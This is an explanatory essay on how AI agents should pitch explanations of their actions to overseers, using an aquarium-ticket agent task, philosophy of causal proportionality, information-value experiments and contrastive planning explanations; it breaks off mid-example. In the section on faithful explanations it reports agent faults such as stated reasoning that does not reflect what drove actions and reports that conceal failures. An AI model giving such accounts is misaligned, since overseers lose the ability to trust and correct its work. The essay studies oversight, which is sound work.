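# Choosing the level of abstraction when AI systems explain their actions to overseers

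## What an overseer needs from an explanation, and what a level is

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as browsing websites, running code and editing files. People responsible for an agent's work need an explanation of why it acted as it did. A single action results from the instruction the agent received, the plan it made, the defaults it left in place and billions of arithmetic operations inside its network. Nobody has time to go through all of these causes, so any explanation has to leave things out. An explanation's level of abstraction is how coarsely it describes the causes, with higher levels leaving out more distinctions.

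### Who oversees, and what they decide

An overseer is a person who must approve, stop, correct or judge what an AI system does or has done. Sometimes this is an appointed role. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to let overseers monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. The article does not specify how detailed an explanation overseers should get. With commercial agents, much of the job falls to the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the person who wants the task done also grants permissions, checks accuracy and tries to foresee consequences, while the agent produces intermediate output faster than anyone can review it.

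An overseer may have to approve a proposal, interrupt the system, correct it or accept a finished result, and these decisions call for different information. Someone approving a payment needs to know about that one click, while someone accepting a final figure needs to know whatever could have made it wrong. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which these decisions come up. The agent first drafts a plan as a list of plain-language steps, which the user can edit and must accept before anything runs. During the run, the user can pause the agent or take over its browser, and the agent must ask before a high-stakes action such as a booking. At the end, the user can check the answer against the record of actions or ask follow-up questions.

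Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of requests to carry out a single step but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users approve single steps by reflex, and in August 2026 it made an automated check of those steps the default on several subscription tiers. The two rates are only loosely comparable, since most single commands are harmless and a plan invites changes. Oversight also varies with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Such an overseer needs to notice partway through that something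 is going wrong, and has little use for a justification of each step.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Explanations contribute to epistemic access, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes as sufficient knowledge of the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. An explanation of past actions that gives the overseer no indication of what to do next does not provide all of this knowledge. The 2024 paper adds that some contexts call for more epistemic access than others, which is why the level of explanation has to be chosen.

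### One answer at six causal layers

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked Magentic-UI how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits to the Seattle Aquarium in a year. Most runs gave a wrong figure. The most common error was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, but the aquarium has a separate ticket price for state residents.

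The arithmetic is short. The Seattle Aquarium's *Membership* page lists a family pass at $249 a year for two adults and up to six children. Children aged 4 to 12 pay a reduced price and those of 3 and under get in free, according to the Seattle Aquarium's *Plan Your Visit* page, so the two-year-old drops out of the sum. If an adult ticket costs *a* dollars and a youth ticket *y*, the saving is

4(2*a* + *y*) − 249 = 8*a* + 4*y* − 249.

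The local paper Seattle Medium put tickets at over $40 for adults and around $25 for children, which makes the saving about $171. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the Seattle Aquarium changes its prices with the date and expected crowds, and takes up to 20% off for people who buy two weeks ahead.

Suppose the agent guesses $25 for the five-year-old, leaves the family out of state, and reports $171. The explanation for that figure depends on the causal layer, which is the stage in the process that produced the action.

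| Causal layer | A true answer to "why this figure?" |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The user asked for the saving over four visits and did not mention where the family lives. |
| Goal | The agent was working out the gap between a year's pass and four days' tickets. |
| Plan | It set out to look up the pass price and the ticket prices, multiply, and subtract. |
| Assumption | It put in an estimated youth price and took the family for non-residents. |
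| Browser step | It found no youth price on the pages it opened, and left the residency box unticked. |
| Network computation | Given the text and screenshots so far, arithmetic on the model's weights made those digits a likely next output. |

All six answers are true of the same run, and they are compatible because each describes a different stage of one chain. An answer doesn't determine the ones in the rows below it. For example, the same goal could have led to a plan to telephone the ticket desk, and the same plan could have run with the box ticked. The answers are not equally useful, though, because a user who heard only the first three would have no particular reason to doubt the $171.

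Finding the layer that a behaviour comes from takes evidence. In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) point out that the same pattern can arise from an agent's underlying network or from the role, objectives and rules around it. Their test is to change the surroundings and see whether the pattern stays. They use two layers and the aquarium table has six, but the test also applies there. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the same agent consistently assumed the user was a Washington resident on the Seattle Children's Museum website, which shows all its prices on one page. On the aquarium's website, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed the user was not a resident. Two websites are thin evidence, but they suggest that the "assumption" about the family depended largely on how each site laid out its prices, and that someone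 who wanted to fix it should look first at how the agent handles default settings on web forms.

### Grain, layer and length

A request for "more detail" can mean a finer grain, a lower causal layer or simply more words. Grain is how finely an explanation describes one given cause. Compare:

- The agent estimated a ticket price.
- The agent estimated the youth price.

Both sentences have six words and are at the assumption layer. The second has a finer grain, so the overseer knows which number to check.

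Now hold the grain fixed and change the layer:

- The agent took the family for non-residents.
- The agent left the residency box unticked.

Both are seven words long, and both distinguish a run at resident prices from one at ordinary prices. But the first refers to an assumption, while the second refers to a browser step that gives the user something to click.

Length can vary alone too:

- The agent estimated the youth price.
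- The agent estimated the youth price and took the family for non-residents.

Here the layer and the grain stay the same, and the explanation gets longer because it names a second cause. Only layer and grain affect the level of abstraction, so an explanation can describe an agent's goal in fifty words without describing anything at a lower level.

Interfaces tend to change an explanation's length and layer together. When Magentic-UI finishes a step of its plan, it collapses the actions under that step to avoid crowding the screen. This shortens the display but also moves it from browser steps up to the plan, so a user who only wanted less to read has changed layers without choosing to. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the resulting problem, which is that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors is too long to read, while a summary of the process can hide errors in carrying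 it out. Part of this problem comes from treating length and layer as a single setting. A short explanation can still expose an error, as the six-word sentence about the youth price does.

### Marr's levels and Dennett's stances

Two older schemes for sorting levels appear throughout this literature. The first comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing system requires three analyses. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and how the system represents the problem. The implementational level covers the physical material that runs the procedure, such as neurons. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reads the computational level more strictly, requiring an account at that level to state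 the goal of the computation, why that goal is appropriate for the system, and the logic of the strategy for reaching it.

For the aquarium task, the computational account is the formula above, the algorithmic account is the steps of looking up, guessing and multiplying, and the implementational account concerns chips. The residency assumption doesn't fit clearly into one level. An agent that mistakes a Seattle family for visitors is either solving a slightly different problem from the one the user had in mind, or solving the right problem with a bad default. Marr had little need for this distinction because the visual system has no user whose intention it could misunderstand.

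Explanations at different levels can be compatible. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic description can remain useful at the computational level even if the underlying procedure is not symbolic. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) reports that, in a debate over what language models can teach linguists, several commentators stressed that a match with human behaviour at the computational level does not by itself justify conclusions about the levels below. Similarly, an overseer can't tell from a correct description of the problem, or even a correct final figure, whether the agent read the youth price or made it up. The available tools also matter. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) holds that questioning a model through prompts works best at the computational level, while mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's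 inner workings, can in principle identify the computations that implement its algorithms.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances a person can take when explaining how something behaves. The physical stance predicts its behaviour from its material and the laws of nature, the design stance from what it was built to do, and the intentional stance by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats his example of a chess program. Saying that the program "wants" to protect its queen is a more practical way to predict its next move than describing its physical workings, and doesn't require a view of what the program really is. Dennett went further and counted as an intentional system anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. List (2025) builds on this idea in *Can AI systems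 have free will?* but expects many readers to think it makes agency depend too much on the observer.

The family might ask why the agent never asked where they live, and the answer depends on the stance. From the intentional stance, the agent believed it had what it needed. From the design stance, Mozannar and colleagues set the agent to interrupt a run as little as possible, for clarifying questions or help, and only after its other components had failed. From the physical stance, the answer is about electronics, and no family could use it. The design answer is the most useful here because it shows the user that the agent's silence doesn't mean it had nothing to ask.

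### Faithful explanations and decisive factors

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the action. Explanations at any level of abstraction can be faithful or unfaithful. "The agent used the youth price on the ticket page" is specific, but unfaithful if the agent guessed the price. "The agent compared the pass with four days' tickets" is coarse, but faithful if the agent made that comparison. Mitchell and colleagues' list of known agent faults includes stated reasoning that does not reflect what drove the agents' actions and reports that conceal failures. A faithful explanation can still fail the overseer if its level of abstraction hides what matters.

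The decisive factor is a cause of the action that would change the overseer's verdict if the overseer knew of it. Whether a cause is decisive depends on who is asking. For a family from Oregon, the residency assumption is correct, so knowing about it wouldn't change their verdict. But in the study, both participants who noticed the assumption asked for resident prices instead.

What an overseer needs to know also depends on the verdict they have to give. The youth price enters the sum four times, so each dollar of error in it changes the answer by $4. An overseer who has to accept or reject the figure of $171 will want to know that the agent guessed that price. If the family only wants to know whether to buy the pass, the guess doesn't matter at these prices, because even if the five-year-old gets in free, eight adult tickets at $40 come to $320, which is $71 more than the pass.

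The family's circumstances can matter much more. Washington residents who hold certain state benefit cards can buy Seattle Aquarium tickets for $5 each. Twelve tickets would cost them $60, so the $249 pass would leave the family $189 worse off. The aquarium also offers these households a $50 membership, which would save them $10. An agent that used ordinary prices could accurately explain its goal, plan and multiplication and still lead this family to buy the wrong pass.

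How should anyone choose the level of an explanation for an overseer who has a particular decision to make and little time? And when can that choice hide the decisive factor, even though every word of the explanation is true?

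## How finely a cause should be described

Choosing a level of abstraction partly means deciding how much detail to include when describing a single cause. Philosophers usually discuss this with an example that Stephen Yablo published in 1992. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Scarlet" describes the target more precisely than "red", but "red" seems to explain the peck better because the exact shade made no difference.

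"Red" and "scarlet" describe the same feature in different detail. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, uses a car crash to distinguish choosing how finely to describe a cause from choosing among different causes. "The car was doing 50 miles an hour" and "the car was doing more than 30" describe the same cause in different detail, and any car that fits the first description also fits the second. A wet road and an angry driver are different causes, since either can occur without the other.

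### Why "red" beats "scarlet"

Yablo's idea was that a cause should contain just enough detail to account for its effect, and no more. This requirement is called proportionality. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, adapted it to his own view of explanation, on which explaining an event means identifying changes that would have made it turn out differently. His 2010 version, which Blanchard (2020) quotes in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, has two clauses:

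- (a) The explanation gives accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different.
- (b) It gives only that information, so the description of the cause contains no distinctions that make no difference to the effect.

To apply the clauses, one has to settle what "scarlet" is being compared with. There are several possibilities.

| The pigeon pecked because the target was... | What follows about other colours | Result |
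|---|---|---|
| scarlet rather than any other colour | A crimson target would have got no peck, which is false. | Fails (a) |
| scarlet, out of a full list of shades | Everything that follows is true, but the list separates scarlet from crimson, which makes no difference to the pigeon. | Fails (b) |
| scarlet rather than cyan | A cyan target would have got no peck, which is true. Nothing follows about crimson or green. | Passes both |
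| red rather than any other colour | Every red target would have got a peck and no other colour would, which is true. | Passes both |

Franklin-Hall's comparison with cyan exposes a gap in the principle, because "scarlet rather than cyan" is a poor explanation that neither clause excludes. Blanchard thinks Woodward also meant to require that an explanation cover the whole range of conditions under which the pigeon would or wouldn't peck. "Red" meets that requirement for colours, but "scarlet rather than cyan" doesn't.

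The right level of detail also depends on which effect someone wants explained. In the aquarium task, with the youth ticket at $25, the annual pass is cheaper whenever an adult ticket costs more than $18.62. If the agent advises the family to buy the pass, the proportional explanation of that advice is that adult tickets cost more than $18.62. The exact price is unnecessary there, though an explanation of the $171 figure needs it.

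### Can a cause be too coarse?

Franklin-Hall's main objection is that proportionality favors explanations that are too broad. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had tickled it or offered it food. We could then say that it pecked because someone showed it a red target, or tickled it, or offered it food. This explanation satisfies both of Woodward's clauses, and it covers more of the conditions under which the pigeon would peck than "red" does. By the standard that favors "red" over "scarlet", it should be better still. But it is plainly worse, because it leaves open whether the pigeon saw a target.

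The problem is general because almost anything that happens could have come about in several ways. If a valley has few rabbits this year, an ecologist might cite last year's boom in foxes. By the overshooting standard, the ecologist should instead cite one very broad cause, namely that there was a boom in foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens. Franklin-Hall says that explanations this abstract cause "a kind of explanatory hypoxia".

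Franklin-Hall considers and rejects one repair that Woodward's own work suggests, which is to prefer causal links that hold under a wide range of background conditions. A red target only works if there is light to see it by, and food may only work if the air carries its smell. The combined cause depends on all of these conditions, so the repair would favor "red". But someone can write the conditions into the cause, for example by specifying a red target in good light or food in moving air, and the monstrous explanation then holds under any conditions. She concludes that Woodward's approach needs some limit on what can count as a cause. One candidate is metaphysical and would admit only "natural" properties. She also cites a practical one from the philosopher John Campbell, which is to prefer causes that people can manipulate.

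Blanchard replies that no such limit is necessary if we keep in mind what an explanation is for. A trainer who hears "red" learns that just swapping the target for a green one would have prevented the peck. A trainer who hears "red, or tickled, or offered food" learns only that ruling out all three would have prevented it. This trainer can't tell whether someone tickled the pigeon, in which case a green target would have changed nothing. The explanation also suggests that stopping a tickle might have worked, though nobody was tickling the pigeon.

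Describing the cause as "red" instead of "scarlet" doesn't create this problem. A target can't be both green and a shade of red, so making it green rules out scarlet and crimson together. Tickling, feeding and colour, however, are independent, so changing one doesn't change the others. Blanchard therefore addresses the overshooting problem by merging possibilities that exclude each other and have the same result, and keeping separate those that can occur together.

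This seems right for explanations of single events, the only kind for which Blanchard defends it. Suppose the family learns that its figure is wrong because the agent either guessed the youth price or missed the residency box. These are independent mistakes, so the family can't tell which correction would fix the figure. The same sentence would be fine in a list of the agent's known faults. Blanchard likewise accepts that if someone asks why pigeons peck in general, a list of all the ways it can happen is a good answer.

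He also allows that the right level of detail depends on what the listener already knows. Two colleagues in the pigeon's laboratory might both know that the room contains a red triangle and a red square. If one tells the other that the pigeon pecked at "a red stimulus", the answer is too vague, because the listener still doesn't know it was the triangle.

### From a requirement to a permission

Woodward later weakened the principle. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had objected to clause (b) with an arithmetic example. Suppose a quantity *Y* equals 6 when *X* is either 3 or 22, and *X* is in fact 3. Clause (b) implies that "*Y* is 6 because *X* is 3" is a worse explanation than "*Y* is 6 because *X* is 3 or 22", which is hard to believe.

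In his 2021 book *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward drops clause (b) and judges an explanation by how fully it sets out how the effect depends on the cause. A complete list of shades does this as well as "red or not red", so the two are equally proportional. Someone who prefers the coarse version may use it, since it loses nothing, but doesn't have to. Woodward called leaving out details of this kind "permissible" in a comment on David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo's essay *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*. Blanchard isn't fully convinced that Woodward had to drop the clause, but he points out that even the weaker version never ranks "scarlet" above "red".

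This change matters for designing explanations for overseers because the 2010 principle counts useless detail as a defect, whereas under the later one a complete log of everything that affected the outcome is as good as a summary. Any reason for shortening the log then has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from the listener's limited time. Woodward says in the same comment that he had set this limit aside and had assumed that mentioning the target's redness takes no more or less effort than mentioning its scarlet colour.

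Kinney and Lombrozo consider a harder case, in which the coarse description loses some information. Suppose that smoking 20 Marlboros a day carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking 20 cigarettes of another brand. Proportionality then favours a description that includes the brand. But someone who has decided to avoid lung cancer by not smoking at all doesn't need to know the brand, so "smoking causes lung cancer" is good enough. Woodward found the idea of trading detail for simplicity mostly plausible, but he doubted that there is a single correct standard for how much detail to give up, because people's goals and circumstances differ.

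### Measuring what a coarse description loses

In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) propose that people prefer the most compressed causal model available, meaning the one with the fewest distinctions, unless the lost information matters to a decision they expect to make. The theory needs one measure of how much information a compression loses and another of how much that information is worth.

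The first measure starts from how much a cause *C* tells us about an effect *E*:

CMI(*C*, *E*) = Σ *q*(*c*) *p*(*e* | do(*c*)) log₂ [*p*(*e* | do(*c*)) / *p*(*e*)]

Here CMI stands for causal mutual information, and the sum runs over every setting *c* of the cause and every outcome *e*. The expression do(*c*) means that someone sets the cause to *c*, as an experimenter would, instead of just observing it there. The term *q*(*c*) is the probability of each setting. The result is in bits, and it is the average amount that someone learns about the effect from the setting of the cause. If *Ĉ* is a coarser version of *C*, the information lost is

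*L* = CMI(*C*, *E*) − CMI(*Ĉ*, *E*).

Kinney and Lombrozo illustrate this with an invented insect, the Bricofly. Suppose 85% of larvae develop blue wings in a warm, humid tank, 70% in a warm, dry one, and 1% in any cold tank. If all four kinds of tank are equally likely, temperature and humidity together provide about 0.55 bits of information about wing colour and temperature alone provides about 0.54, so ignoring humidity loses about 0.01 bits. If the warm, humid figure is also 70%, humidity makes no difference and the loss is zero. If it is 98%, the loss is about 0.06 bits. The same formula applies when a description omits a background condition, such as whether someone sprayed the larvae with water.

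Kinney and Lombrozo tested the theory in six experiments with 2,364 participants. In the first, people read results like these and rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include various statements in a summary. One statement attributed blue wings to a warm tank, and another to a warm, humid tank. When ignoring humidity lost nothing, participants rated the shorter statement higher on average. At a loss of 0.01 the ratings did not differ significantly, and at 0.06 participants rated the detailed statement higher. The preference for compression is real but mild, since only 36% of people rated the shorter statement strictly higher even when ignoring humidity lost nothing. That share fell to 21% at a loss of 0.01 and 10% at 0.06.

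Participants in that experiment saw all the statements together, and some might have rated the short one lower because it seemed redundant. The second experiment therefore had participants rate the short statement before they saw the others. The share who preferred it fell from 39% at zero loss to 10% at 0.04 bits and 2% at 0.11 bits.

The third experiment tested a rival theory, that people favour the cause whose presence makes the biggest difference to the probability of the effect. Kinney and Lombrozo constructed data for which this theory and their own made different predictions. Participants' ratings of the statements changed when two data sets differed only in information loss, but stayed much the same when they differed only on the rival measure.

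### Measuring what the lost information is worth

The second measure is the value of information, which is how much better a person's decision turns out, on average, when the person has a given piece of information. For a set of observations *O*,

VOI(*O*) = Σ *p*(*o*) max E(*u* | *a*; *o*) − max E(*u* | *a*).

The first term is the average result when the person sees *o* and then picks the best action *a*. The second is the result when the person picks the best action without seeing *o*. E(*u*) is expected utility, which measures how good the result is for that person. The value of the information lost in going from *O* to a coarser *Ô* is VOI(*O*) − VOI(*Ô*), which is zero whenever the person would do equally well with either. If the person's only aim is to predict the effect, and predictions are scored in a suitable way, this value equals the loss in bits. With any other aim, the two can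 differ.

In the fourth experiment, participants chose which headache medicines a pharmacy should stock. Medicines with Type-1 Reptol helped 85% or 98% of patients, depending on the version of the experiment, and those with Type-2 Reptol helped 70%. Another ingredient helped almost nobody. Some participants had to stock any medicine that helped at least 50% of patients, so they could ignore the type of Reptol, while others had a threshold of 80% and needed to know the type. Participants then rated statements for a summary to a colleague. Those with the 50% threshold rated "Reptol" and "Type-1 Reptol" about equally, while those with the 80% threshold clearly preferred "Type-1 Reptol", especially in the 98% version. The experimenters excluded 408 people for failing comprehension checks and kept 372, but they report similar patterns with everyone included.

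Moving the bar mostly changed the rating of the short statement, which people penalised when it left out useful information. They rated the detailed statement about the same whether or not its detail was useful. This looks more like Woodward's permission to be coarse than like a requirement, although rating one extra word takes a participant almost no effort.

In the fifth experiment, 400 people wrote down what they had learned without the data in front of them. More of them singled out the better type or compared the two when the bar was higher, and more wrote that Reptol works whichever type it is when the bar was lower. This second shift was statistically significant only for summaries that mentioned the two types to dismiss the difference, not for those that just said "Reptol". So people often compressed what they had learned by adding a few words to rule out a distinction, which also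 shows the reader that the writer had considered it.

In the sixth experiment, participants in a role-playing game saw how strong five remedies were and could then buy one of two note cards to use later. The short card cost 100 gold coins and showed that mushrooms were stronger than flowers. The longer card cost either 100 or 120 coins and ranked all five remedies. When the cards cost the same, a large majority bought the longer one. When the longer card cost 20 coins more, many bought the short card instead, especially if the remedies within each group were nearly equal in strength. In a second version, price again affected the choice, but the amount of valuable information missing from the short card had no significant effect.

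The experiments give good evidence that people adjust grain to the decision they face, and weaker evidence that they adjust it in close proportion to the amount lost. They also bear only indirectly on oversight. All the participants were recruited online in the United States, and they learned each causal system in a few minutes. More importantly, the statements were general, such as "Reptol reduces headaches", while an overseer usually asks about a single event. Kinney and Lombrozo regard explaining a single event as a different task, possibly with different norms. They cite a 2017 study by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people preferred concrete explanations of single events even when the extra detail didn't help predict anything. The explanations people prefer for a single event may therefore be a poor guide to the grain they need, and it is safer to work out the value of the information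 directly.

### An invented example: where did the price come from?

The following numbers are invented. An agent reports a price, which has one of three sources:

- an official page, 70% of the time, and then the price is wrong in 2% of cases
- a third-party page, 20% of the time, and then it is wrong in 5% of cases
- the agent's own estimate, 10% of the time, and then it is wrong in 60% of cases

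The overseer can accept the price or check it. Checking costs 10 and always prevents the error. Accepting costs nothing unless the price is wrong.

Suppose first that an accepted error costs 100. If the explanation leaves out the source, the overseer faces an overall error rate of 0.7 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 8.4%. Accepting every price therefore costs 8.4 on average, less than the 10 that each check costs.

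Now suppose the explanation includes the word "found" or "estimated". An estimated price has an expected error cost of 60, so the overseer pays 10 to check it. A found price is wrong about 2.7% of the time, for an expected cost of about 2.7, so the overseer accepts it. The average cost is 0.9 × 2.67 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.4, which is 5 less than without the added word.

Separating official pages from third-party pages leaves the average cost at 3.4. The expected costs of accepting them are 2 and 5, both below 10, so the overseer accepts both kinds.

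If an accepted error costs 300, accepting every price without knowing its source would cost an average of 25.2, so the overseer checks them all at a cost of 10 each. If prices are labelled "found" or "estimated", the overseer accepts the found ones, at an average cost of 8, and checks the estimated ones. The overall average is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. With all three sources labelled, the overseer accepts official prices, at a cost of 6, but also checks third-party prices, because accepting one would cost 15. The average falls to 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.2.

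The table adds three other error costs.

| Cost of an accepted error | Source not reported | "Found" or "estimated" | All three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 300 | 10 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 400 | 10 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 600 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The right level of detail depends on the stakes, but higher stakes don't always call for more detail. When the loss from an error is only 10, the overseer accepts everything, and when it is 600, the overseer checks everything. In both cases, describing the source doesn't help at any level of detail, because it can't change what the overseer does. Distinguishing official from third-party pages helps only when the loss is between 200 and 500.

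In the row for 400, "found" covers prices with an average cost of about 10.7 if accepted, so the overseer checks them all, just as if the explanation hadn't mentioned the source. Yet most of them came from official pages and were safe to accept. By the measure of information loss, "found or estimated" carries about 0.16 bits about whether the price is wrong, and the third category adds only about 0.003 bits. At an error cost of 100, "found or estimated" is worth 5 and the third category adds nothing. At 400, "found or estimated" is worth nothing by itself, but adding the third category makes the explanation worth 1.4, so someone who chose the level of detail by counting bits would choose wrongly.

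The table leaves out the effort of reading. If the third category takes the overseer an extra 0.5 worth of attention each time, it is still worth including when an error counts as a loss of 300, since it reduces the loss by 1, but not when an error counts as 100. The calculation also assumes that someone knows how often each source is wrong. For a real agent, those rates would have to come from testing.

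### What listeners infer from the grain

How finely a speaker describes a cause can also reveal what the speaker considers important. If a colleague says "Reptol works" when the data show that one type works better, a listener may conclude that the colleague doesn't think the difference matters.

Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) studied such inferences in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*. In one scenario, participants saw the share of pupils at different schools who qualified for an advanced algebra class. Among schools with few recent immigrants, the share was 60% where most pupils were white and 45% where most were not. Two teachers summarised the data. One said that attending a school with few recent immigrants improved results, and the other said the same of majority-white schools with few recent immigrants. Participants then judged which teacher probably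 thought a school was adequate if 30% of its pupils qualified, rather than 50%. Both groups of schools meet the 30% threshold, so a teacher who uses it can ignore the racial difference, but only the majority-white schools meet the 50% threshold.

Of 147 participants, 68% matched the simpler statement to the teacher with the lower bar, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so the inference is common but far from universal. On one of the three topics, bicycle ownership, the majority was too small to rule out chance. In other experiments in the series, participants who knew the data and the speaker's bar could predict which statement the speaker would choose, and those who knew the statement and the bar could make reasonable guesses about the data.

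The speakers in these studies were all people, whereas an AI agent's wording does not necessarily reflect a judgement about what matters. It may come from a fixed template or from an interface that collapses steps to save space. Overseers may well infer such a judgement anyway. Someone who reads that the agent "found" a price could take the missing detail to mean that the source makes no difference. In the invented example, that would be harmless when an error costs 100, but when an error costs 300, an overseer who accepts every "found" price is accepting third-party prices that would have been worth checking.

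## The question asked: explaining why this rather than that

An overseer who questions an agent's answer usually has an alternative in mind. "Why $171?" might mean "why $171, when I get $183?" Philosophers call the alternative a foil. A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between the action and the foil, and can leave out everything they have in common. The foil helps settle which cause to describe, while proportionality concerns how much detail to give about that cause.

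### What makes the difference

The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a widely used test, the difference condition, in 1990. To explain why *P* happened rather than *Q*, one must cite a cause of *P* that has no corresponding event in the history of not-*Q*. A corresponding event is one that would have done for *Q* what the cause did for *P*.

Suppose the aquarium family phones the ticket desk, hears that a youth ticket costs $28, and works out a saving of $183. The agent's figure differs because it estimated the youth price at $25, so the explanation is at the assumption layer. Now suppose another user expected $420, the price of all the tickets. The agent's figure differs from that one because the agent subtracted the $249 pass, since its goal was to find a saving. That explanation would be useless to the family, who also subtracted the pass, as would the estimated youth price to the second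 user.

In 2021 the computer scientist Tim Miller restated Lipton's condition using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables linked by equations. One equation is enough here:

saving = 4(2*a* + *y*) − *m*,

where *a* and *y* are the adult and youth prices and *m* is the amount subtracted for the pass. In Miller's version, an explanation pairs two values of the same variable. The actual value must be part of what caused the actual result. The other value must be different, and it must be part of what would cause the foil if someone changed the situation to bring the foil about. If several variables differ in this way, the full explanation includes them all. For the foil of $183, the pair is *y* = 25 and *y* = 28. For $420, it is *m* = 249 and *m* = 0.

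An adult price of $41.50 would also give a saving of $183, so the number alone doesn't show which difference the overseer has in mind. Users do have different alternatives to the same figure in mind. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices change from day to day and wanted different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only.

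### Guessing the foil

People often leave the foil unstated. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing anything.

*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses this story to introduce two experiments on how listeners work out the foil. In the first, 200 people in the United States read 15 short scenarios, such as Sally opening a window in a hot room. One group chose what a person asking "Why did Sally open the window?" probably meant. The other groups chose what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The choices of foil correlated most strongly with answers about what could have happened instead (*r*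 = 0.82), and less strongly with answers about closeness (0.62) and what people expected beforehand (0.58). Learning what Sally did seems to change which alternatives come to mind.

In the second experiment, four language models did the same task. Llama-3.1-70B picked the foil that people chose most often in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 did so in 10, but two smaller models did so in only 6 and 5. Newer models may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people asking a chatbot why something happened may need to state the foil.

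Stating the foil doesn't guarantee a sound answer, though. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) gives an example from degree planning in which a language model was asked directly why a programming course was not in the third semester. It replied that moving the course there would break the prerequisites of other subjects, but it had assumed this without checking. The paper's remedy is to work out a graph of reasons first and then have the language model put those reasons into words. This matters for oversight because a user who asks "why not do it this way?" may have found a mistake, and a model that assumes the foil is impossible will defend the mistake.

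### Using the foil to set the level

A foil is also evidence about what the overseer doesn't know. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati built a method on this idea in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) and extended it in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021).

The method is for planning programs, which work from an explicit model of their task. The model contains facts that can be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

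The method makes the model more abstract by deleting a fact everywhere it occurs. This can remove obstacles but never add any, so every plan that works in the full model still works in the abstract one. Some plans that fail in the full model will also appear to work, which is how a user with a coarse understanding of the task comes to suggest them.

The possible models form a lattice, a network in which each link deletes one fact. The full model is at the bottom and the most abstract models are at the top. With five facts that a user might not know, there are up to 2⁵ = 32 models. The method then goes as follows:

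1. The user proposes a foil, in the form of a complete alternative plan.
2. The program keeps only the models in which that plan would succeed, since the user evidently thinks it would.
3. From those, it takes the most abstract.
4. It searches for the cheapest set of facts that makes the foil fail once they are back in the model.
5. It tells the user those facts and how the actions depend on them.

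If *F* is the set of foils and *M* is the user's model, an explanation is a set of facts *E* such that, once *E* is restored to *M*, no plan in *F* reaches the goal.

The program has no access to *M*, so it uses the most abstract models. Restoring a fact can only add obstacles, so an explanation that rules out the foil for the least informed user also rules it out for anyone who knows more. Sreedharan and colleagues also show that, when the program builds its abstractions by deleting facts in this way, the minimal explanation for the most abstract models is also minimal for the user's real model.

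### The rover that goes back to base

The main example is a Mars rover that has to sample a rock, which it can only do with its battery above 75%. The charge is too low at the start, so the rover plans to drive to the lander, reset there to recharge, drive to the rock and take the sample. The user might be unaware of any of five facts: whether the battery is above 25%, 50% or 75%, whether the rover's store is full, and whether its solar panels are active.

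A newcomer asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock and sample it. In the full model, this plan (the foil) fails because of the battery. If the 75% threshold is deleted, the remaining preconditions hold and the plan succeeds, so the newcomer's model must lack that threshold, though it might lack other facts too. Restoring the 75% threshold makes the foil fail, but restoring the 50% threshold would not, because sampling doesn't depend on it.

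An engineer instead asks why the rover doesn't drive to the rock, charge from the solar cells there, and then take the sample. This plan already includes charging the battery, so explaining that sampling needs energy would be pointless. The plan fails because charging from the cells requires active panels, and the rover's panels are inactive.

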